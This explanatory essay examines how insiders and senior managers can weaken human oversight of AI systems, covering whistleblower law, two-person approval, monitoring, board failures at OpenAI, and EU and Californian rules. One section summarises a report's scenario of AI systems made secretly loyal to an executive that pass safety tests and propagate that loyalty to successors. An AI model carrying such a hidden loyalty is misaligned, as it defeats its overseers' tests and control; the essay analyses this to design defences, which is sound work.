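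Even a broad law leaves employees with the problem of proving retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the current proposals, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her colleagues probably couldn't either. A dismissal can frighten people who believe it was retaliation, even if it wasn't.

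Two of the laws also require employers to keep people informed about their reports. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. The EU directive requires employers to acknowledge a report made through their internal channel within seven days and give feedback within three months. It is too early to say how much people use these rights. California's attorney general must publish yearly figures starting in January 2027, and the AI Office does not appear to have published any for its own channel.

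## Which safeguards limit the damage an insider can do?

Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only after someone has noticed a problem. In the first version of their paper, Ditz and colleagues assign three countermeasures to insider threats: intrusion detection, transparency, and governance and audits. These work much better against some of the six insider acts than against others.

An intrusion detection system collects and stores records of activity on an organisation's computers and networks, and searches them for signs of an attack. Some look for known patterns of attack, and others for activity that is unusual for a particular account. If a technician at the eye clinic deleted stored alerts at three in the morning, the system might raise an alarm because he had never edited those files.

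The system has nothing to flag when the medical director adds a second signature to the response policy, or when the business director takes two doctors off Friday's rota, because each is using authority she already has. The clinic could usefully set the system to notify a safety officer of every change to the policy or the rota, but someone would still have to work out how each change affects the doctors.

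Transparency means letting others see how the AI system and the organisation work. Ditz and colleagues point out that security specialists don't usually count it as a safeguard, but it makes attacks easier to detect and audits easier to carry out. Governance is the set of rules on who may decide what, and audits check whether people follow those rules and whether the rules work. The table shows how all three countermeasures apply to the six acts.

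| What the insider does | Intrusion detection | Transparency | Governance and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies monitoring data | May catch edits to stored records, but not readings that were false from the start | Overseers can compare the dashboard with the log | An auditor can compare the log with an independent channel |
| Alters documentation | May catch an unusual edit, but not one by the manual's usual editor | A version history shows the deleted warning | A second person with up-to-date test results approves changes |
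| Changes the response policy | Nothing to flag | Doctors can see the new rule, its author and the reason given | Someone outside the director's command approves changes, and drills test them |
| Leaves the team understaffed | Nothing to flag | Staff can compare the rota with the workload | A staffing minimum that the business director can't change alone |
| Sets harmful incentives | Nothing to flag | Staff and auditors can read the bonus rules | Seeded errors show whether doctors' decisions have changed |
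| Creates a culture of fear | Nothing to flag | Of little use, since threats are rarely in writing | An auditor can look for a fall in reports and interview staff in private |

Intrusion detection therefore partly covers two of the six acts. Governance and audits cover all six in principle, but they depend on auditors who are competent and free to report what they find. Those conditions are hardest to meet when the insider is the director.

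### Separation of duties and two-person approval

The person who runs a safeguard may be the insider. If one administrator manages both the assistant's log and the intrusion detection system, he can alter the log and suppress the detection system's alerts. Separation of duties prevents this by dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. The clinic could assign the two systems to different administrators and have an outsider keep the checkpoints for its tamper-evident log.

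Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single act, such as deleting an alert, by requiring two people to agree to it. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn describes such a rule as routine in handling nuclear weapons and says that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. He also points out that a small guard force may not have enough people to follow the rule. A clinic with two administrators would have the same problem whenever one was on holiday, so the rule requires a minimum number of staff.

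Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If two people must agree to an act and their chances are independent, the probability that both are corrupt is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But two colleagues may share a grievance, a friend or a blackmailer. If one person's corruption makes the other's 20% likely, the probability is:

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

That is twenty times as high, though still only a fifth of the risk with one person acting alone.

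An honest approver can also let a harmful act through by signing without reading. In the table, one person proposes the act and another approves it. The last two rows assume that honest approvers sign without reading 30% of the time.

| The second person | Chance that a corrupt proposal goes through |
|---|---|
| There isn't one | 1% |
| Is independent and always checks | 0.01% |
| Is linked to the first and always checks | 0.2% |
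| Is independent but often signs unread | 0.31% |
| Is linked to the first and often signs unread | 0.44% |

With these figures, careless signing weakens two-person approval more than a link between the two approvers does. A clinic that chose approvers from different departments but gave them fifty forms a day would gain much less than it expected. It should reserve two-person approval for the few acts that could seriously weaken oversight.

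Stopping the assistant should also not require two-person approval. If either of two people can refuse a stop, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is about 2%, twice the figure for a single person. Two-person approval makes an act harder for everyone, so it should apply to acts such as deleting alerts, cutting the staffing minimum or restarting a system after a stop.

### How two people can fail together

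A safeguard that requires two people to act together can fail when both are threatened. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) explains that the vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves took the managers' families hostage, forced both men to help, and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

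Insiders also conspire voluntarily. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved more than one insider. In CERT's American cases, about 6% of the insiders worked only with colleagues. Yet when Bunn and a co-author surveyed nuclear security experts, no expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Conspiracy could be more common in an organisation with a two-person rule, because a malicious insider there has a reason to look for a partner.

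Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding backup people or equipment can make security worse. In a common-mode error, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, as the kidnappings did. In social shirking, people do less because they expect others to do the work. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanism is plausible, but it can't measure how often real guards fail this way.

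Bunn and Sagan describe a case in which two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew about an American army psychiatrist's emails to an extremist abroad. Each office believed that the other was monitoring the emails, but neither was. In 2009 the psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

To be more independent, the clinic's second approver should have a different manager and her own source of information, and she should reach her own view before she sees the first person's. Software could also pick her at random. Suppose a corrupt technician has one accomplice among 50 qualified approvers. If he chooses who signs, he can get the accomplice's signature every time, but the software would pick the accomplice only 2% of the time. The software would also have to record refusals so that nobody could keep asking until the right name came up.

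### Looking for suspicious employees

Some organisations try to find malicious insiders before they do harm. They check people's backgrounds before hiring them, then monitor their computer use, collect colleagues' concerns and investigate anyone who stands out. But malicious insiders are so rare that even a very good test will flag mostly honest people.

Suppose 5 of an organisation's 10,000 employees are malicious, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag:

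0.9 × 5 = 4.5 malicious employees

0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100 honest employees

Of the about 104 people on the list, 4 or 5 are malicious. That is about 4%, compared with 0.05% of all employees. It therefore makes sense to start an investigation with the people on the list, but being on it is very weak grounds for suspending someone.

Repeating the test flags more innocent people. If the organisation ran it every month and its errors were independent each time, about 11% of honest employees, more than 1,100 people, would be flagged at least once a year. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, applying it to the 104 suspects would leave about five people, four of them malicious. But if both tests relied on the same computer records, they would probably flag the same honest people, such as the administrator who often works at night.

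Real tests are unlikely to be this accurate. Martin and Mercer write that security staff are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk, and they call the evidence base "flimsy". Some personality traits, such as narcissism, are linked to only a slightly higher risk.

Bunn and Sagan cite a more encouraging study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of them before the attack, and their organisations had ignored it. But the study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way. If 5% of honest employees also worried their colleagues, an organisation with 10,000 staff and 5 saboteurs would have about 505 people to look into, and roughly one in a hundred would be a saboteur. Colleagues may also remember a saboteur's behaviour as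 more worrying than it seemed at the time, because they now know what he did.

The same study found that 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Most people who go through such an event never sabotage anything, so it would be a poor test of character, but the clinic can use it to decide when to be careful. For example, it could routinely end a technician's access to the logs at the moment it dismisses him, without accusing anyone.

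Bunn and Sagan think that reducing resentment is neither very difficult nor expensive. They recommend setting up complaint procedures that lead to action, recognizing good work, and dealing with bosses who bully. These measures have an advantage over any test because the clinic doesn't have to know which employees might otherwise turn malicious, and nobody suffers from a false alarm.

### What false alarms cost

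An investigation can harm an innocent person even if it clears her. Her manager may suspend her or pass her over for promotion, and her colleagues may avoid her. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, faced charges of stealing weapon designs to share with China. According to Bunn and Sagan, the charges were never proven in court, and the judge eventually apologised to him for his treatment.

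False alarms also wear out the people who check them. At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences there and set off several detectors. Guards didn't check the alarms until the three had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. The protesters were outsiders, but a security team with a hundred innocent suspects could also become slow to investigate the next one.

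*No Dark Corners* (Catrantzos, 2010) argues against leaving the problem to a few corporate monitors and wants employees to take responsibility for security within their own teams. Colleagues have context that a computer record lacks, and would know that the administrator works at night because he has a new baby. But a duty to watch one another could add to a culture of fear, and colleagues may say nothing anyway. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, a worker at five American nuclear plants who told fellow union members, "if a holy war comes, look out." The rules required them to report such remarks, and apparently none did. Mobley was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

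### Does monitoring for leaks deter honest reports?

Software that looks for leaks may flag people who copy many files, open records unrelated to their own work or send documents outside the organisation. A doctor who wants to report a fault in the assistant could leave computer records much like a thief's, because she might do all three. She needs examples of its errors, including some from colleagues' patients, and she may have to send them to a regulator.

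If she expects the security team to question her, she may decide not to collect the evidence. In the earlier model of reporting, monitoring that raised her chance of punishment from 10% to 13% would be enough to stop her from reporting, even if her reports usually worked and the clinic monitored staff only to protect patients' data.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that the theft of secrets is a real danger, as the conviction of the former Google employee shows. Records can also protect honest staff. If an alert disappears and everyone suspects a doctor who argued with the director, an access log may clear her within an hour. The clinic can limit the harm monitoring does to reporting by leaving its reporting channel unmonitored. It could also let a flagged employee explain herself to someone outside her line of command before it acts.

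If the prosecutors' account of the recorder at OpenAI is right, the company's records of the engineer's questions about where leaders met helped investigators connect him to the room after the security team had found the device. The case supports keeping records for investigations, but it offers little evidence about whether a programme could have identified him beforehand, since many employees presumably had innocent reasons to ask where a meeting was.

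The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of new models used email, so fear of surveillance didn't stop them. But we can't tell from this case how many others stayed silent. Neither case measures how monitoring affects honest reporting. A chain of clinics could measure this by introducing leak monitoring at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and comparing the number of fault reports at clinics with and without it.

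### Does it matter whether it was sabotage?

Most safeguards work regardless of the insider's motive. A staffing minimum, for example, works against both a saboteur and an ordinary budget cut. Bunn and Sagan quote a security expert who believes that careless or complacent staff are a greater threat than malicious ones, so safeguards that worked only against malice would miss much of the problem.

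The clinic also shouldn't wait for proof of intent, which can take years. The findings that two Australian officials had acted dishonestly over Robodebt came about eleven years after the events of 2015. If the second-signature rule keeps doctors from stopping the assistant, the clinic should cancel the rule that day and ask the director about her reasons afterwards.

Some motives don't fit either description. Bunn and Sagan mention a man who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that the plant needed better security, and who hoped for a reward. If so, he acted deliberately and dangerously while believing that he was helping.

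Still, a saboteur, unlike a bad manager, studies the safeguards in order to get around them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to check whether he was under investigation, and he changed how he met his contacts when he felt close to being caught. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially strict review. At the clinic, those people are the administrator of the intrusion detection system and the safety officer who plans the drills.

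A saboteur can also choose when to act. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday, because work in the next building kept setting it off. If material left the vault by mistake, the gap would matter on about one working day in five, but a thief could choose that day. Averages therefore measure the danger from carelessness better than the danger from sabotage, and a clinic guarding against both has to examine its riskiest moments separately.

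Suppose 2% of the clinic's shifts are especially risky because the assistant has just received an update, and the oversight team is short of staff on 12 shifts a year. If the shortages fell at random, the chance of three or more falling on risky shifts would be only about 0.15%. The yearly total of 12 would be the same whether the shortages were random or deliberately timed. Three shortages on risky shifts would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove sabotage, because the supplier might release its updates in August, when half the doctors are on holiday.

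Motive matters most after the clinic has found the damage. If the director made an honest mistake, correcting the rule, perhaps with some training, may be enough. If she meant to weaken oversight, she has probably done so in other ways too. The clinic would then have to suspend her access and check the rotas, bonus schemes and documents she controlled.

### Tested and untested safeguards

Far more people have recommended these safeguards than have tested them. Ditz and colleagues leave the evaluation of how well such measures protect human oversight to future research. *Talk for the 58th Annual ASIS Meeting* (2020), a set of slides for security professionals, lists the two-person rule and insider threat mitigation among "largely unstudied" human factors in security. The long use of two-person rules with nuclear weapons shows that people can work under them, but we can't tell how many attacks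 the rules have prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have attempted one without them.

Tamper-evident logs did well in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, but their physical equivalent, seals meant to show whether anyone has opened a container, did badly in a study that Bunn and Sagan cite. The testers defeated all 120 types of seal in ways that the usual inspections would have missed, taking about five minutes on average. Some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones when people used them as staff do in the field. The mathematics protecting a log is much stronger than a seal, but the clinic's staff still have to compare the log with its checkpoints, and a laboratory test can't show whether they will.

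Tests can mislead when the people being tested know what to expect. Guards at Y-12 earned "outstanding" scores in mock attacks, and their employer, Wackenhut, collected $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that Wackenhut's managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target.

Bunn and Sagan admit that realistic tests of insider protections are very difficult. A convincing mock attack could endanger the testers or the plant, while a test that staff know about doesn't show how they normally behave. Testing is easier for an eye clinic than for a nuclear site because many of the acts it worries about are paperwork. The chain's safety officer could occasionally send approvers a harmful rule, such as one that requires a signature from a consultant who is never there, and withdraw it before it takes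 effect. If the approvers signed 6 out of 20 such rules, the chain would have reason to think that they often sign without reading, and that two-person approval provides far less protection than it would expect from the 0.01% figure.

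## Who can check senior managers who weaken oversight?

Most of the eye clinic's safeguards depend on the safety officer at the chain that owns it. He approves policy changes, sets the doctors' pay for oversight and sends out the fake rules that test the approvers. Suppose the chain's chief executive wants the diagnostic assistant to run without interruption until she sells the company. She appoints the safety officer, sets his budget and receives his reports.

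A senior manager at a healthcare chain can weaken oversight of its AI assistant without tampering with logs or threatening anyone. She can cut the budget of the employee who oversees the assistant until the drills for stopping it end, or give the power to approve policies to a committee she chairs. If he reports that doctors can't stop the assistant at night, she decides whether the chain's directors see the report. If he persists, she can replace him with someone who has never run a drill.

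The diagram by Ditz and colleagues has the same problem. Nobody in it ranks above the overseers' superiors, and the external advisory board has no privileges within the system.

A check on the chief executive therefore has to come from people she doesn't control. Four questions help to judge whether it will work.

- Who appoints and pays the people doing the checking? Boeing paid the representatives who approved parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and many of them reported undue pressure.
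- What can they see without permission? The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt relied on officials for an account of the legal advice, and one of them misled him.
- Can they stop anything? A tax official asked the department behind Robodebt to "cease and desist", and the scheme ran for two more years.
- To whom do they report? A warning that goes only to the person it concerns is easy to bury.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

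A company's board is the usual check on its chief executive, because it can dismiss them. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Employees threatened to leave en masse, and four days later OpenAI decided to rehire him. Only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the new board.

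Helen Toner, one of those who left, explained her reasons in a podcast the following May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about "the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that this made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. If she is right, the directors could dismiss the chief executive but lacked the information to judge the safeguards they were responsible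 for.

According to Toner, the board took so long to act because Altman could always offer a harmless explanation. Any one incident might have been a misunderstanding. A board that considers each incident separately may never find one serious enough to justify a dismissal, even if the incidents together would.

Hetzner also describes a dispute over resources at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He said management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. His complaint resembles understaffing to weaken oversight, but a company can also cut a team because it disagrees with the team about priorities.

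### What the outside review found

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the events. According to OpenAI, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

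That seems to contradict Toner, but both accounts could be true. Directors may stop trusting a chief executive who misinforms them about safety processes, even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons for removing Altman. This confirms that the directors thought he had not been candid with them, but doesn't establish whether they were right.

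WilmerHale's review found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

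WilmerHale had wide access, but a committee of OpenAI's own board had hired it and received its findings. OpenAI published a summary and kept the full report private, so outsiders can't check what the firm found about the information on safety processes. After the review, Altman rejoined the board, and the company created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

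### The testimony in 2026

Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company and Altman in 2024. Musk alleged that they had abandoned OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026.

In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

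Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman was at times deceptive and told different people opposite things. Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

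Musk also had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore did not settle who was telling the truth. Neither the review nor the trial established that Altman deliberately weakened safety oversight, so he can't be counted as a malicious insider.

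The case is better evidence about boards. The directors depended on executives for information and on the staff to stay, because a company whose employees all leave is worth very little. They could dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. The directors might have done better if they had given employees evidence to examine, though some of it may have been confidential.

In 2024 Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One company's experience can't prove their claim, particularly when the people describing it lost the dispute, but it does show that a board with unusual formal powers may still fail to hold a chief executive to account.

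### Designing checks that don't presume trust

Democracies have long had to deal with powerful people who may abuse their positions. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka describes the paradox that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may be untrustworthy. Fixed terms and independent courts are useful even when officials are honest, because citizens don't have to take their honesty on faith.

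The same approach can apply to people who oversee AI and to those who check them. An organisation would have to justify its oversight in writing, with evidence that it works. Groups would make the most important decisions, and the people affected could appeal against those decisions. Auditors would serve fixed terms, have limited powers and publish what they find.

Fixed terms matter because an auditor may go easy on a client who can hire her again. Suppose the clinic's chief executive pays an auditor €50,000 a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for nine more years. If a critical report carries a 60% chance of losing it, her expected loss from writing one is:

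0.6 × 9 × €50,000 = €270,000

If the auditor had a single three-year term that nobody could shorten or renew, a critical report would not affect how long she kept the job. But she might need a year to learn how the assistant works, and would leave two years later. The chain could appoint two auditors with overlapping terms, so that one always knows the system.

The chief executive also shouldn't choose which audits other people see. Suppose oversight has a serious weakness, and each auditor has a 60% chance of reporting it. With one auditor, the chance that it goes unreported is 40%. If the chief executive hires three, whose judgments are independent, and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to:

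1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%

If senior managers commission three audits of their oversight and publish only the most favorable, the public is less likely to learn of a weakness than if they had commissioned one and published it. An outside register that lists every audit when it begins would prevent this, because readers could see that two audits were missing and ask what they found.

Group decisions also have limits. In a group of two, one corrupt member can block a decision. In a group of three, the other two can outvote him, but this offers no protection if the chief executive appoints all three.

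### When leaders control the AI workforce

Employees can restrain a chief executive by refusing to carry out an order, warning outsiders or leaving. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI replaced those employees. The report is mainly about the risk that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, but much of its argument applies to leaders who want to escape oversight inside a company.

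In the report's scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey her. She tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to her, and those systems build the same loyalty into their successors. No human employee needs to know about this. Eventually a government or an army might deploy systems that pass its safety tests but still serve her.

Staff don't always side with the people checking a leader. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to leave helped bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. But a leader who needs thousands of employees to stay still has to persuade them, which wouldn't be necessary with an obedient AI workforce.

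Forethought considers senior executives the most significant insider threat, because they may have or demand permissions to remove a system's safeguards. It recommends dividing development between teams and storing a hash of the finished model in several places, so that others can tell if someone changes the model. A matching hash would not show that the model was trustworthy to begin with.

It also recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's internal workings, training data and training code, including the code's change history. If a company refuses, the paper's fallback is for internal teams to do the deeper audit and outsiders to do a shallower one. That would be a weak check on a chief executive who appoints the internal team.

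The report accepts that there is a real risk of a leader removing all these protections, but argues that a company can't by itself remove some of them, such as government oversight. Removing others would be damaging or easy to notice if they were already working well and many people understood the reasons for them.

The report analyses possible futures, not an actual plot. Its scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, which could outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks. Its advice about executives' permissions is useful well before such AI exists, because a chief executive can already order an employee to give her access.

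### What the EU AI Act will require

A law can bind a chief executive whatever she writes into company policy. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The table gives four relevant articles and how a senior manager might weaken oversight despite them.

| Article | What it requires | What a senior manager might still do |
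|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Control who reads the records |
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | Forbid overseers to use the controls |
| 15 | Systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure | Misuse authority without attacking the system |
| 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Describe a weak arrangement as adequate |

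A provider, such as the supplier of the eye clinic's assistant, develops a system or has it developed. A deployer, such as the clinic, uses it at work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for putting the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias mainly on providers, when the work setting can also cause that bias. The clinic's managers, not the supplier, decide how many scans each doctor has to check.

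Article 26 therefore comes closest to covering a harmful manager. The medical director's second-signature rule may mean the clinic has failed to give its doctors the necessary authority, and the posts the business director left empty may mean it has failed to give them the necessary support. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that either director meant harm.

Enforcing the article will be harder because the duty falls on the clinic and the same directors may write the clinic's answers to the regulator. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A patient may discover a missed retinal disease later than that, so the clinic should keep its logs longer.

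#### Does Article 15 leave out employees?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities. On a narrow reading, this doesn't cover a technician employed by the clinic, because he isn't a third party and is authorised to use the system.

The article can be read more broadly to include the clinic's technician. It concerns the system's design, which is mainly the supplier's job, and the technician is a third party to the supplier. He would also be unauthorised if he used his account to change something outside his permissions. This reading is practical because the supplier has to defend the same weakness whether the attacker is a stranger or a technician.

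Even the broader reading would not cover the second-signature rule, because that rule exploits a vulnerability in the organisation rather than the software. No court will have settled what the phrase means before the article applies.

Other parts of Article 15 may fill some of the gap. They call for an appropriate level of cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate training data. These measures are not limited to attacks by third parties, so an employee who corrupts the assistant's training data would fall within that wording more easily. Regulators would still have to rely mainly on Article 26 for managers who change policies or cut staff.

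### Rules for developers of the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, was published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and explicitly includes insiders among the threats that developers should protect against.

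The code also says developers should give enough staff, money and computing power to the people who manage severe risks. They should set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, give risk assessors enough independence, and not retaliate against people who raise concerns with the authorities. The code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to speak up.

The code sets no minimum number of staff, so a chief executive could still present a small team as well resourced. It also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, but allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find qualified ones. The code doesn't cover the eye clinic.

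California's SB 53 bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also not misrepresent how they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It also gives some employees whistleblower protection.

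This ban covers a senior manager who misleads outsiders, but only about risks that the law defines as catastrophic. It would not cover a clinic's false claim about its error rate. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties", which avoids the ambiguity in Article 15.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so enforcing its ban on false statements depends on someone else discovering the falsehood. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in May 2026, as reported by Ortutay and O'Brien. Bad publicity would probably deter such a company more than the penalty would. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains a similar ban.

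### Company policies and the White House accord

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 protected its models against many kinds of thieves, but the security standard the company was then adopting did not cover theft by "sophisticated insiders." This limit is understandable because people with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights are very hard to stop. When a safety policy mentions "insider threats," readers should therefore check which insiders the company means.

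OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company's leadership make final decisions about safeguards after advice from an internal group. The board could reverse those decisions, but this is a strong check only if directors have accurate information, which Toner says the board lacked in 2023.

A company can rewrite such a policy itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Companies need to correct mistakes, and a new version may be better. But if the people a policy restrains can also change it, outsiders should at least see the old and new versions side by side, with reasons for each change.

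In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This combination is sensible because an auditor can inform directors who would otherwise hear only from management. The accord is voluntary, however, so a company that later dropped its auditor would suffer embarrassment but break no law.

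### Comparing outside checks

The table applies the four questions to bodies that have examined senior decision-makers or could do so.

| Who checks | Who appoints and pays | What they can see | Can they stop anything? | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The board elected its own members | Mostly what executives told them, according to Toner | They dismissed the chief executive, who was back within days | They gave the public a short statement |
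| WilmerHale | A committee of OpenAI's new board | More than 30,000 documents, and witnesses who cooperated | No | The committee; the public got a summary |
| The Ombudsman in the Robodebt case | The government | Documents and answers from officials, some of them misleading | No, only recommend changes | The public |
| The EU's AI Office | The European Commission | It can demand documents and access to general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission |
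| A civil court | The state | Evidence from both sides and sworn testimony | Yes, if somebody brings a valid claim in time | The public |

None of these checks does well on every question. A court can compel people to testify, but it acts late, and Musk's case was decided on a filing deadline. The AI Office has much stronger powers than a hired law firm, but it isn't present when a manager decides to skip a test.

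Embedded evaluators might be able to check senior managers. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who sit with the staff could notice an unfilled post or a cancelled test that would never appear in an annual report. But they may also become friendly with the people they evaluate, or start to worry about losing their place.

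The promises are most useful if the evaluators have guaranteed access. If an executive has to approve each request for a log, he learns what the evaluator suspects and can delay her. An agreement could list the records she may open at any time, such as test results, the staffing of safety teams and all changes to response policies. The company would have to log any refusal and report it to somebody outside the company.

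An outside auditor's pay should come from a fund that all the audited companies contribute to and an independent body manages. The auditor should send findings to the company's board and a regulator at the same time, so that the chief executive can reply to them but can't hold them back. Some findings would have to stay confidential, because publishing an unfixed weakness could help attackers.

The hardest question is whether an evaluator should be able to stop a test or a release. If she can only write reports, a company in a hurry may finish before anyone reads them, but if she can halt work indefinitely, one mistaken or corrupt evaluator could do a lot of damage. A possible compromise is to let her pause the work for 48 hours while the regulator decides whether to extend the pause. This would work only if the regulator had people on duty who understood her report, and if the test or release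 could safely wait two days.
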